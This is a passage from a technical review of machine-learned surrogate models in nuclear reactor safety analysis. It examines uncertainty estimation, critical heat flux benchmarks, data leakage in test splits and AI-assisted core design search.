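A learned closure relation inside a code has a related problem, because its output changes the flow that supplies its next input. When Abulawi and colleagues first connected their network to SAM, the error in eddy viscosity was 45.3 percent at 30 seconds, well inside the training period. The network had learned from flow fields calculated on a fine mesh, and SAM's coarse mesh produced different ones. They retrained the network six times, each time on all the flow states SAM had produced so far, and the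 error fell to 4.8 percent. When they retrained it on only the latest run, the average error over the 120 seconds stayed near 35 percent.

During retraining, the closure's errors at first offset those of the coarse mesh. SAM's velocity error at 30 seconds was lowest, at 13.5 percent, after the second retraining, when the eddy viscosity was still wrong by 29 percent. As the network improved, the errors stopped canceling and the velocity error rose to between 18 and 20 percent. A team that judged the closure only by the final velocities would have stopped retraining too early and kept a worse version. Similarly, the old fuel codes' good gas predictions masked temperatures that were too low.

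### Good averages and bad cases

Papers on surrogates usually lead with an average score, which is a poor guide to how the surrogates perform on the accidents they predict worst. In the severe-accident study, the median R² was about 0.94, but a tenth of the accidents scored below 0.65, and the surrogate failed outright on a few percent. *Toward Developing Machine-Learning-Aided Tools for the Thermomechanical Monitoring of Nuclear Reactor Components* (2025) describes a network that reconstructs temperatures inside fuel rods from four readings on the cladding. Its R² was above 0.99, but it failed to reproduce the nearly constant temperature that the reference calculation gave for the bottom of the cladding.

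Even a high-percentile error can greatly understate a surrogate's worst error. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compared networks that predict how mixtures of chemicals evolve. Their largest error was typically two to more than ten times their 99th-percentile error.

Finding rare failures also takes many tests. If a surrogate fails on 3 percent of accidents, the chance that 100 random tests include no failure is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it fails on 0.3 percent, the chance is about 74 percent, and the developer will probably report no failures. An analyst who then runs the surrogate on 100,000 cases should expect about 300 failures.

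The direction of the errors also matters. On most steps, the earlier version of the severe-accident network underpredicted the temperatures and pressures that rise during an accident. Jeong and colleagues conclude that their surrogate is unsuitable for establishing safety margins, and recommend it for screening accidents and for sensitivity studies.

### Five ways to estimate uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a new case from known cases and gives more weight to those nearby. It also supplies an uncertainty. With a single known run and no noise, the standard deviation at a new point is

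s × √(1 − r²)

where s is the typical variation of the output and r is the assumed correlation between the new point and the known one. If s is 100 °F, a close point with r = 0.9 has an uncertainty of 44 °F, and a distant one with r = 0.1 has almost the full 100 °F. So the band widens automatically as the model moves away from its data. However, r comes from an assumption about smoothness. Two runs on either side of a sudden jump may look close together, and the band between them will then be too narrow.

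Dropout sampling estimates a neural network's uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units each time it makes a prediction. Developers already do this at each training step to stop the network from memorizing its examples. Because different units are off each time, the same input gives slightly different predictions, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, each of which predicts a value and a standard deviation. The combined variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the predicted values. If each network predicts a standard deviation of 20 °F and the predicted values have a standard deviation of 30 °F, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 30²) ≈ 36 °F. The method can detect disagreement among the networks, but not a mistake they all share because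 they were trained on the same data.

The parameters of a Bayesian neural network follow probability distributions, so its prediction is a distribution too. Calculating those distributions exactly is impractical for networks of useful size, so developers approximate them.

In conformal prediction, the developer holds back some cases, records the model's error on each, and uses those errors to set the uncertainty band for new predictions. The method does not depend on how the model works, so it can be used with any model, including a physics code.

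The other methods produce uncertainty bands that can be mistaken for guarantees but usually aren't. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026), a study of how reactor metals swell under radiation, notes that a model's 90 percent interval need not contain 90 percent of the observations. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), a study of general physics simulations, bands meant to contain 90 percent of the true values contained only 18 to 43 percent with dropout, depending on how many units were switched off. Bands from ensembles contained 52 percent with two networks and 72 percent with seven.

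### Two tests

Wu and colleagues compared the methods by checking whether their uncertainty bands contained the stated share of the data, were no wider than necessary, and widened outside the training range.

The first test used artificial data, so the right answer was known. The points followed the curve x + 0.02x² + 5 sin x for x between 0 and 10, with random noise whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at the ends to 1.0 in the middle. A good band would be ten times as wide in the middle as at the ends.

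| Method | Band in the artificial test |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process, assuming equal noise everywhere | Nearly constant width |
| Dropout sampling | Nearly constant width |
| Simple conformal prediction | Constant width, by construction |
| Bayesian network | Slightly wider where the noise was larger; contained the most points |
| Conformal prediction, scaled by a second neural network | Followed the noise in part of the range |
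| Conformal prediction, with decision trees for both prediction and scaling | Close to the true band |
| Deep ensemble | Close to the true band |

The data covered the whole range evenly, so this test could not show what happens outside it.

For a realistic test, Wu and colleagues used SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. Operators had measured the neutrons along the height of each fuel assembly by irradiating copper wires and counting the radiation they gave off. The models predicted the count from the height along the assembly and the position of the control rods. The counts had an error of about 7 percent. The control rods can move 600 mm, but in the recorded cycles their positions covered only about 100 mm of that range, and unevenly.

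Ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout all followed the measurements closely in the two fuel assemblies shown. Ensembles had the narrowest 95 percent bands, Bayesian networks had somewhat wider ones, and dropout had the widest. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that ensembles may underestimate the uncertainty where conditions vary a lot, and that dropout may overestimate it where they don't.

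The ranking by width is weak evidence of which method is better, because a narrow band is better only if it still contains the promised share of new measurements. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, dropout fell short of that share by the larger margin. The gap in the control rod positions is more interesting, but this test did little to examine it. Wu and colleagues judged that gaps and extrapolation had little effect on the results for the control assemblies, which suggests that the test cycle stayed close to the usual positions. An operator who moved the rods to a position 300 mm away would be relying on a band that nobody had checked there.

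### What 99 known errors can guarantee

Suppose a developer tests a surrogate on 99 accidents that weren't used in training and ranks the errors by size, ignoring their sign. These 99 values divide the number line into 100 gaps. If the next accident comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to fall in any gap. Since 95 of the gaps lie below the 95th smallest error, the next error has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than that value. If the 95th smallest error is 28 °F and the surrogate predicts 2110 °F, the 95 percent interval runs from 2082 to 2138 °F.

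Conformal prediction works for any model and any distribution of errors. *Conformal prediction for uncertainties in nucleon-nucleon scattering* (2025) notes that a badly fitted model gets a wide uncertainty band, which is what an engineer would want. The study also warns that the method's guarantee can fail if the data are not exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

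Safety analysis often violates this condition. The molten salt closure had errors of about 3.5 percent inside its training period, and a band calibrated there would have been far too narrow at 120 seconds, when the error was 50 percent. Searching for the worst accident violates the condition less obviously. An analyst who runs a surrogate on a million cases and picks the hottest has not drawn a case at random, even if every case lies within the training range. The calibration errors were measured on ordinary cases, and the hottest case may be unusual in a way that makes the surrogate inaccurate.

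The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose that, out of 900 mild accidents and 100 severe ones, the band contains the true value for 891 of the mild accidents but only 59 of the severe ones. It has still covered 950 of the 1,000 cases, which satisfies a 95% guarantee. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for different groups of cases, which gives a guarantee within each group, or by scaling the band with an estimate of how difficult each case is. Nichols and colleagues scaled the bands for neutron data, using one additional network to estimate the original model's error and another to estimate the Monte Carlo noise. The bands became much narrower for the same coverage, and values outside them were closer to the band than before. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case from a finite set of calibration errors.

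A 95/95 bound is stronger than the conformal guarantee in a different respect. The 99 calibration accidents are themselves a random selection, and some selections happen to contain few large errors. The band really covers 95 percent of future cases only if at least five of the 99 errors exceed the true 95th percentile of the surrogate's errors. Each error has a 5 percent chance of doing so, which gives a probability of

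1 − Σ C(99, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.56, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(99, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 99. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence, as in the calculation behind the 59 code runs, has to use the 98th smallest error, which raises the probability to 0.96. If that error is 45 °F, the interval for the same prediction now extends to 2155 °F. The data and the surrogate are unchanged, and the margin to the 2200 °F limit shrinks from 62 to 45 °F.

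If the developer calibrated the surrogate against code runs, neither figure covers the code's own error.

### A screen for unfamiliar accidents

Instead of putting a band on every prediction, a developer can try to decide which predictions to accept at all. Jeong and colleagues measured how far each predicted accident strayed from the plant conditions in the training data. If the variables were independent, the distance would be

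d = √(Σ ((x − mean) / standard deviation)²)

summed over the ten variables, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels. The actual formula also accounts for correlations between them. The surrogate's score for an accident is the average of d over the whole prediction, and nobody has to run MAAP on the accident to calculate it. Jeong and colleagues accepted accidents with low scores, about 37 percent of the total, and would send the rest to MAAP.

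This worked very well by one measure, which counts a prediction as a failure if it is worse than a simple average. Each of the four trained versions accepted roughly 200 of 550 accidents, and none of the accepted predictions failed. For a single version, zero failures in 202 cases would normally imply, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 1.5 percent. The assurance here is somewhat weaker because the researchers chose the acceptance level using the same accidents.

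The screen worked less well by a measure closer to what a safety analyst needs. Jeong and colleagues also counted a prediction as wrong if the peak temperature at the core exit was off by more than 100 °C (180 °F), if the predicted time of reaching 1204 °C was off by more than an hour, or if only one of the two calculations reached that temperature. The four versions accepted 26, 11, 8 and 26 such predictions, or 8.8 percent on average. Without the screen, the reference version got 21.3 percent wrong. The screen therefore helped, but the distance was barely better than chance at ranking accidents by this kind of error, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 for outright failures.

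A predicted peak temperature that is 100 °C too low may still be ordinary for a damaged reactor, so a wrong prediction can stay close to the training data throughout. Conversely, the accident with the worst overall score had a peak temperature error of only 39 °C. Before relying on any warning of this kind, an engineer has to decide which error would change the safety conclusion and test the warning against that error.

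The surrogate also relied on results from MAAP, the code it was meant to replace. Its inputs included the times at which pumps and sprays started and stopped, and some of those times depended on when MAAP calculated that the plant would reach the triggering conditions. When the researchers froze these inputs at their starting values, the earlier version of the network became useless, with a median R² of −4.68.

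### Does physics-informed training remove these failures?

In physics-informed training, the network pays a penalty for violating known equations as well as for missing the data. The quantity to minimize is

data error + λ × equation error

where λ sets the weight of the physics. The developer can calculate the equation error at any point, including points without a simulation or measurement, so the method adds information exactly where the data have gaps.

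Recent tests show modest gains. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, adding a penalty raised accuracy from 95.1 to 95.9 percent and made the calibrated bands 7 percent narrower, with slightly better coverage. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, a physics-informed network consistently had a smaller maximum error than the two other networks tested, but its error in the worst extrapolated case was still 15.6 times its average error.

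Building physics into the network's structure is stricter than a penalty, but it rules out only some wrong answers and still allows many others. Abulawi and colleagues proved that their closure gives the same answer if someone rotates the reactor or renumbers the mesh cells, and that its eddy viscosity can never be negative. These properties held exactly during the last 50 seconds of the test, but the error still reached 50 percent.

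The conservation equations that SAM solves around the network may have helped more. With the final closure connected to the code, the eddy viscosity error grew from 4.5 percent at 60 seconds to 29.7 percent at 120 seconds, while the velocity error fell from 18.9 to 14.1 percent. Canceling errors may explain part of this, since the coarse mesh accounted for most of the velocity error throughout. The result is still encouraging for designs in which a network supplies one quantity and a code solves the conservation equations.

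A penalty also allows small violations that add up. The uncooled fuel rod in the earlier example heats up by about 600 °C before it reaches the licensing limit. A persistent 5 percent error in its energy balance would shift the temperature at that point by 30 °C, just over the threshold for a significant error. The equations also need closure relations and material properties, so a penalty based on the conductivity of fresh fuel would have pushed a network toward the same wrong temperatures that the old fuel codes calculated.

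### Claims about speed

People accept these risks mainly because surrogates are fast, but researchers have often overstated their speed. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79 percent) had compared their model with a weak baseline. A baseline is weak if, for example, the conventional program is inefficient or calculates far more precisely than the network does. The review also found evidence that researchers tended not to publish negative results.

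The review covers fluid dynamics in general and work published up to 2024, so its percentage doesn't transfer directly to reactor surrogates in 2026, but the question it raises still applies. Abulawi and colleagues report that SAM with the learned closure needed 0.17 core-hours for the 120-second test, against 330 for the detailed simulation. It was about 1,900 times faster by that measure but less accurate, with velocities that differed from the detailed simulation's by 17.7 percent. They also made a fairer comparison with SAM's ordinary turbulence formula, which took 0.11 core-hours and had an error of 37.6 percent. Compared with that formula, the network uses about 50 percent more computing time and roughly halves the error. Neither comparison includes the computing time used for training.

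Jeong and colleagues did not time MAAP, and they do not claim a net time saving. Their screen sends 63 percent of accidents back to MAAP, so even a surrogate that took no time to run could make a large study only about 1.6 times as fast. That figure excludes the thousands of MAAP runs needed to train the surrogate.

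## How well do machine-learned models predict critical heat flux?

Most tests of reactor surrogates compare one calculation with another. But laboratories have measured critical heat flux tens of thousands of times, so engineers can test machine-learned models and established methods against the same experiments.

A fuel rod reaches critical heat flux when a film of steam covers its cladding in a pressurized-water reactor, or when the thin layer of liquid on the cladding dries out in a boiling-water reactor. The cladding then heats up quickly, so every rod has to stay below the critical value with some margin, and this limits the power of many reactors. A model that predicts too high a value is dangerous because the plant then has less margin than its operators think.

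Like machine-learned models, physics codes take the critical heat flux from fits to experiments, so they have no special advantage here and the argument from conservation laws hardly applies. Some of the older fits that the codes use are formulas called correlations, and Biasi, Bowring and W-3 are among the best known. The other standard method is a look-up table. Groeneveld and colleagues published its current version, known as the 2006 table, in 2007. It gives the critical heat flux of an 8 mm tube for each combination of pressure, flow and steam content, and a correction factor of (D/8 mm)^−0.5 adapts the value to other diameters D.

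### The tube database

The NRC has published 24,579 measurements of critical heat flux, nearly all the data behind the 2006 table. They span 60 years, and all are from vertical, evenly heated tubes with water flowing upward. The tubes are 2 to 16 mm wide and 5 cm to 20 m long, and the measured heat fluxes run from 50 to 16,339 kilowatts per square meter. The data come from 59 sources, but the five largest supply about 54 percent of the points, and one supplies a single point.

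A model's score on these data depends heavily on which inputs it gets. In an evenly heated tube, conservation of energy requires

x = 4qL / (GDh) − s / h

where x is the quality at the outlet (roughly, steam's share of the mass flow), q is the heat flux, L is the tube's length and G is the mass flow per unit of cross-section. The heat needed to boil a kilogram of water is h, and s is the heat needed to bring a kilogram of inlet water to the boiling point. The outlet qualities in the database come from this kind of balance, with the measured critical heat flux as q. A model that received every other quantity could rearrange the equation and get the right answer without learning anything about boiling.

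Developers therefore leave out some inputs. Inlet-based models use the tube's dimensions, pressure, flow and inlet conditions, but not the outlet quality. Local models use only the diameter, pressure, flow and quality at the point of interest. Semilocal models use these four inputs and the length.

Adding the tube's length to the inputs considerably narrows the possible heat flux. Suppose an 8 mm tube has a flow of 2,000 kilograms per square meter per second and an outlet quality of 0.3, with h at 1,500 kilojoules per kilogram and s between 100 and 400 kilojoules per kilogram. The heat flux must then be between 1,100 and 1,700 kilowatts per square meter if the tube is 2 m long, and between about 370 and 570 if it is 6 m long. A network can learn this pattern from the data, but it comes from the energy balance of an isolated tube. In a fuel bundle, water mixes between neighboring channels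 and the heating varies along each rod, so the same length no longer implies the same range. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) advises against using length as an input unless the developer can justify it.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency benchmark

The Nuclear Energy Agency used the database for an international comparison. Participants trained models on it and then predicted 560 further measurements that only the organizers knew. In *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) report 47 submissions from 30 institutions on one slide and 48 from 31 on another. Most submissions were neural networks, and 17 were based on decision trees. Westinghouse, Framatome and the NRC took part.

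On the public database, the best models had errors three to five times smaller than the look-up table's, but that comparison included points the models had trained on. A more reliable comparison used blind points within the range of the database, where the lowest errors were two to three times smaller than the table's, still a large improvement.

About 250 of the blind points lay outside the range. For tubes wider than 16 mm, the best models had about half the table's error, but accuracy generally dropped a lot, especially for neural networks. The table has no values for very high flows, so the models can't be compared with it there. Models based on decision trees seemed to extrapolate better. An ordinary decision tree gives the same answer for every tube wider than the widest in its training data, which prevents wild predictions but also keeps the model from following a trend beyond that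 width.

The organizers also asked for predictions in which one input varied and the others stayed fixed. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, but they disagreed widely where data were missing, even inside the range of the database. An example network in the benchmark's specification had a mean error of 8.0 percent over the whole database, compared with 19.8 percent for the table. But for a 6 m tube at high pressure, its prediction fell from 658 kilowatts per square meter at a diameter of 2 mm to 305 at 5 mm, then rose to 450 at 8 mm, while the table's values fell smoothly over the same diameters. The database has no 2 mm tubes longer than 0.7 m, so the network was predicting across a large gap in the data, even though both the length and the diameter were within its training range.

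The second phase will test uncertainty estimates and how well models transfer to other shapes, but it has no results yet. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, submissions for ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes are due in September 2027, and fuel bundles come after that.

Some preliminary work for this phase is discouraging. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, compiled 651 tests of evenly heated tubes and 888 of unevenly heated ones. They trained a network on the evenly heated tubes, and its accuracy fell sharply on the others. Established methods were also less accurate on the unevenly heated tubes. The root-mean-square error of the look-up table rose from about 20 to 36 percent, even with a correction for uneven heating, and that of Bowring's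 correlation rose from 27 to 74 percent. These calculations used a version of the dataset that the compilers later corrected.

### Hybrid models in a working code

A hybrid model starts from an established formula and adds a correction learned by a neural network. If the formula gives 1,200 kilowatts per square meter and the network estimates that this is 150 too high, the hybrid predicts 1,050. The network has less to learn, which helps most when data are scarce. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with nine training points. A network without a formula had an error of 48 percent, while both hybrids had errors below 6.4 percent, slightly lower than those of their formulas alone.

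Furlong and colleagues put three inlet-based models, a plain network and two hybrids, into CTF, a physics code that calculates the flow of water and steam in the channels between fuel rods. On held-out tube data, the mean error was 2.9 percent for the hybrid built on Bowring, 3.3 percent for the plain network and 9.0 percent for Bowring alone. These averages leave out the 12 largest errors for each model. The hybrid's worst error was 607 percent, compared with 109 percent for Bowring and 68 percent for the plain network, so starting from an established formula did not prevent extreme errors.

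They also tried the models on the Bennett series, 224 British tests that are not in the database. The plain network's mean error was 7.8 percent and the Bowring hybrid's was 6.1 percent. The Biasi hybrid, which had been the least accurate of the three on the held-out data, had the lowest error, 3.6 percent. The Bowring and Biasi formulas alone each had errors of about 9.5 percent. Some of the increase in error probably comes from the tests themselves, because thermocouples 8 to 30 cm apart could locate the critical point only roughly.

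In the follow-up, *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (September 2026), Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues trained local and semilocal versions of a plain network, a Bowring hybrid and a hybrid built on the look-up table. They trained each version 20 times with different random starts and data samples. On 1,216 held-out tube measurements, the look-up table alone had a mean error of 20.0 percent, while the best model, the semilocal table hybrid, had a mean error of 8.3 percent. The hybrid was off by more than 25 percent on 5.9 percent of the measurements, or about 72 points, compared with 22 percent for the table alone.

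The local version of the same hybrid had a mean error of 12.7 percent, so including the tube's length reduced the error by about a third. The plain semilocal network had a mean error of 8.8 percent, so the table reduced the error much less than the length did.

The Bowring formula's error on tubes was 100.5 percent in the 2026 study and 9.0 percent in the earlier one. Most of that difference seems to come from how the researchers solved the formula. Suppose a tube reaches its critical point at 1,000 kilowatts per square meter, and the formula gives 1,400 for the steam quality measured there. The 2026 study used direct substitution, which compares those two values and gives an error of 40 percent. The earlier study used a heat balance, which accounts for the extra steam that stronger heating would produce and the lower critical value that results. If each extra 100 of heating lowers the formula's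 answer by 100, heating and formula agree at 1,200, and the error is only 20 percent. A claim that a network's error is a tenth of Bowring's therefore means little without the method used to calculate Bowring's error.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

In a reactor's bundles of fuel rods, water flows sideways between channels, spacer grids disturb the flow, and some rods are hotter than others. In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) first tried local models trained on tube data on eight tests of one five-by-five bundle. The table hybrid had a mean error of 1.3 percent, but high and low errors cancel in that figure. The average size of its errors was 6.4 percent, still far better than the 21.3 percent of the table alone. In six of the eight tests, the hybrid's prediction was too high, which is the unsafe direction.

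The September study was much larger. It used a database, published by the Electric Power Research Institute in 1982, of tests on bundles from several fuel vendors. Furlong and colleagues simulated 4,935 tests of square bundles and got usable results for 4,863. They did not retrain the models on any bundle data. The table below shows average absolute errors.

| Method | Mean error, tubes | Mean error, bundles | Median error, bundles | Bundle tests off by more than 25% |
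|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 20.0% | 28.6% | 23.5% | 45.7% |
| W-3 | Not tested | 31.7% | 24.5% | 49.0% |
| Bowring | 100.5% | 54.1% | 36.9% | 64.6% |
| Local plain network | 13.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| Local Bowring hybrid | 14.7% | 39.1% | 28.7% | 56.7% |
| Local table hybrid | 12.7% | 22.6% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Semilocal plain network | 8.8% | 21.8% | 18.3% | 32.0% |
| Semilocal Bowring hybrid | 9.8% | 30.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
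| Semilocal table hybrid | 8.3% | 27.3% | 21.8% | 43.2% |

The model that did best on tubes was barely better than the look-up table on bundles, so a developer who picked it for its tube score would have gotten almost none of the expected improvement. The local table hybrid and the semilocal plain network were still clearly better than the established methods, though by much less than the tube results suggested. The local Bowring hybrid was worse than both W-3 and the look-up table, apparently because it kept much of Bowring's error.

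The gains also depended on the bundle. On bundles of four by four rods, the local table hybrid cut the table's median error from 25.4 to 13.4 percent, and the share of errors above 25 percent from 53.6 to 21.7 percent. On five-by-five bundles, the median error fell only from 19.8 to 16.1 percent, and the share of errors above 25 percent only from 37.7 to 35.8 percent. The semilocal table hybrid did worse than the table on five-by-five bundles, and also on evenly heated bundles as a group. The local plain network was slightly worse than the table on three-by-three bundles, but there were only 176 such tests.

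The local table hybrid's typical bias stayed within 10 percent across almost the full range of pressure, flow, temperature and steam quality. The table and W-3 tended to underpredict at high pressures and flows. All nine methods tended to underpredict on bundles, which is the safe direction. The results are least informative at low flow, where CTF failed to reach a solution in about a quarter of the tests.

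CTF's errors also affect every score. CTF took the measured bundle power as an input but calculated the local flow and steam quality. In one bundle, changing only the coefficient for mixing between channels moved the calculated margin by more than 45 percent. Furlong and colleagues took their mixing formula from separate experiments, so they did not tune it to favor any of the nine methods, but another reasonable choice might still change the ranking.

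### Did leaving out the length help?

Local models leave out length, on the argument that it carries information about the tube experiments that is misleading in a bundle. Furlong and colleagues expected local models to show the clearest advantage under uneven heating, but they didn't. Semilocal models generally did at least as well on unevenly heated bundles as on evenly heated ones. Leaving out length helped the table hybrid but hurt the plain network and the Bowring hybrid.

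This is weak evidence either way. The researchers trained each model 20 times but tested only one version of each on bundles, and versions with similar predictions for tubes can differ outside the training data. The result also seems to conflict with the sharp loss of accuracy that Bourisaw and colleagues saw under uneven heating, but their network had far fewer training points, and the tests differ in too many other ways to say which result is more typical.

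The diameter probably caused more trouble than the length. For bundles, CTF supplies a heated equivalent diameter, which is four times the flow area divided by the heated perimeter. In a round tube, this equals the tube's diameter. For the channel between four 9.5 mm rods spaced 12.6 mm apart, it is about 11.8 mm. If one of the four rods is replaced by an unheated tube of the same size, the heated equivalent diameter rises to 15.7 mm, although the channel has the same shape. A network trained on tubes treats the larger value as a wider tube. In a third of the bundle tests, the heated equivalent diameter was above 16 mm, the largest diameter in the training data.

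Only 36 percent of the bundle tests fell within the combinations of inputs that the semilocal models had trained on, compared with 49 percent for the local models. Surprisingly, some models still beat the established methods.

### How new were the test data?

Developers usually test their models on measurements held back at random. Zhao, Shirvan and colleagues (2019), in *On the prediction of critical heat flux*, tested a hybrid of a lookup table and a machine-learned model this way and found 95 percent of the data within 10 percent of the prediction. Repeating the test with ten different held-out groups gave nearly the same result as a single split, but this is not independent confirmation, because they chose the held-out data at random in both cases.

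Experimenters typically set up one tube and change the conditions in small steps. The NRC database was screened for duplicates, but near neighbors remain. For the semilocal inputs in the September study, the typical distance from one tube measurement to the nearest other was 0.033, on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation. With 90 percent of the data in the training set, there is about a 90 percent chance that the set includes a held-out point's nearest neighbor, and about a 99.9 percent chance that it includes at least one of the three nearest. The typical bundle test was 0.845 from the nearest training point, about 26 times the typical distance between neighboring tube measurements.

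Testing a model on near neighbors of its training data is fair if the model will be used only between closely spaced measurements. But neighbors often come from the same laboratory and share its calibration errors, which a network can learn along with the physics. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) shows how misleading a random split can be in another field. In its solar cell data, 56.9 percent of the test devices had a duplicate in the training set. When the researchers kept duplicates on the same side of the split, the error of a simple look-up model rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, no better than always predicting the median.

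The critical heat flux models have clearly learned more than that, because they also beat the look-up table on the benchmark's blind data. But their advantage is smaller there, which suggests that scores on familiar data overstate how well the models predict new data. The NRC database labels every point with its source, so developers could hold out all the data from some laboratories for testing. Neither CTF study did this with its tube data.

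Separate datasets can also overlap. Bourisaw and colleagues flagged 187 of their 651 evenly heated tests as confirmed or possible repeats of tests in the NRC database. The Bennett tests are not in that database, but it contains 198 points from an earlier Bennett report, with similar pressures and some similar tube dimensions. The look-up table and the hybrids that use it also have an unfair advantage on the held-out tube data, because Groeneveld and colleagues built the table from nearly all of the same measurements.

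### The correlations used to license fuel

The look-up table, Bowring and W-3 are general methods. W-3 was designed for rod bundles, but it dates from the 1960s and was not designed for any current fuel. Le Corre and colleagues say that reactor design and safety analysis still require correlations fitted to tests of the particular design over a limited range. Neither CTF study included such a correlation, so the machine-learned models have not yet been compared with the methods they would have to replace.

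Licensing also uses a different measure of accuracy. Analysts divide the predicted critical heat flux by the actual heat flux at the worst point in the core, and the ratio has to stay above a 95/95 limit. If the measured values divided by the predicted ones average 1 and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the limit is

1 / (1 − kσ)

where k is about 1.76 for 500 tests. A correlation with a standard deviation of 8 percent would have a limit of about 1.16. Westinghouse's WRB-1, a correlation fitted to bundle tests, has a limit of 1.17.

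The local table hybrid, the best tube-trained model, would need a higher limit. Its predictions were off by more than 25 percent in 29.1 percent of the bundle tests. If more than about one in six of those predictions were too high, then more than 5 percent of all its predictions were more than 25 percent too high, and the limit would have to be above 1.25. This is very likely, because its errors were the most evenly balanced between high and low of all nine methods. With a limit of 1.25, fuel could run at no more than 80 percent of the predicted critical heat flux, compared with 85 percent for a limit of 1.17, so the plant would produce less power.

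That comparison is unfair to machine learning, though. A vendor fits its correlation to bundle tests, usually with the same code that will analyze the plant, so the fit compensates for some of the code's errors in calculating mixing. The networks were trained only on tube data. A fair trial would fit both kinds of model to the same bundle tests, hold out entire bundle designs for testing, and calculate both 95/95 limits with the same code. Furlong and colleagues propose retraining their models on part of the bundle data, which would be a first step. For now, the evidence supports replacing general methods such as the look-up table with the better networks, at least where the networks' training data are dense, but not replacing a correlation licensed for a particular fuel.

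## When does supporting computation become part of the decision?

A network that supplies the critical heat flux inside CTF changes the calculated margin directly, so it is clearly part of the safety decision. Most uses of AI in safety analysis affect the result less directly. An AI tool proposes a core design, picks the accidents to simulate or writes an input file, and a validated physics code then does the calculation. People call these uses "supporting", which suggests the code would expose any mistake the AI made. An analyst can check this by assuming the AI output is wrong and looking for a later step that would reveal the error. If there is no such step, the conclusion depends on the AI as much as on the code.

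### Searching for a core design

Operators of a boiling-water reactor have to decide where each fuel bundle goes, when to move the control rods and how to vary the water flow as the fuel burns. They have far too many combinations to try them all. The NRC's research staff are developing BALTO (Boiling Water Reactor Autonomous Learning Tasks Optimizer) for this problem. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as autonomous software that optimizes core designs to meet safety and efficiency goals.

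The NRC needs realistic reactor cores for its own accident calculations, although it doesn't design cores for plants. *Autonomous Control Algorithms to Simulate Boiling Water Reactor Cycle Depletion* (Hudson, Tehrani and Yarsky, 2021) sets out a plan that seems to have led to BALTO. An algorithm would adjust the fuel loading, rod pattern and flow in PARCS, the NRC's neutron code, until it had a typical core for a given fuel design. The staff would then simulate accidents in that core. These generic models would help the staff check licensees' results, especially where uncertainty is high and margin is low, but they would not be part of any licensing action. Searches of this kind take a lot of computation. The paper cites one earlier method that needed about 100,000 runs of a core simulator, and a neural network that needed about 10,000 runs for training.

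Design search is the safest of the supporting uses because the physics code can recalculate the core that the search finally proposes. A bad proposal fails that check, and overlooking a good design costs money but doesn't endanger anyone.

However, the staff can't use PARCS to determine whether a core is typical. If the core selected with BALTO had a more even power distribution than real cores, the NRC's independent calculations would give results that were too mild, and the staff might be reassured by a comparison that provided little evidence.

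A search can also select a design because of errors in the code. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true peak cladding temperature of 2100 °F, and the code's error varies randomly between designs with a standard deviation of 20 °F. The lowest calculated temperature will be about 65 °F too low on average, because the search selects the design with the largest underestimate. The effect is smaller in practice, since similar designs usually have similar errors. But a code that is unbiased on average will still tend to underestimate the peak temperature of the design a search selects.

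This matters more for tools that look for cheaper fuel. *Pressurized-Water Reactor Core Design using Multi-Objective Plant Fuel Reload Optimization Platform* describes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the best designs so far to minimize fuel cost and lengthen the time between refuelings under many constraints. The cheapest acceptable design will often lie next to a safety limit, where a small error in the code matters most.

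### Calibrating a code's inputs

Calibration results go into the code, so an error in them affects every later run. In *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, Yao, Yee and Lien (2026) calibrated a model of NACIE, an Italian test loop in which about a metric ton of molten lead-bismuth circulates by natural convection. The model runs in Flownex, the program X-energy uses for its short-term accident calculations. Four inputs were uncertain: the heater power, the flow resistance, the heat lost to the surroundings and the conductivity of a powder-filled gap in the heat exchanger. The researchers looked for combinations of these values that agreed with the measurements.

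They ran Flownex 800 times and trained a surrogate on 720 of the runs. Each run produced 10,000 values: five quantities at 2,000 points in time. The values varied together so regularly that five numbers captured more than 99 percent of the variation, so the surrogate only had to predict those five numbers. On the other 80 runs, its average error was below about 2 percent of each quantity's range, and its error on the hardest run was below about 5 percent.

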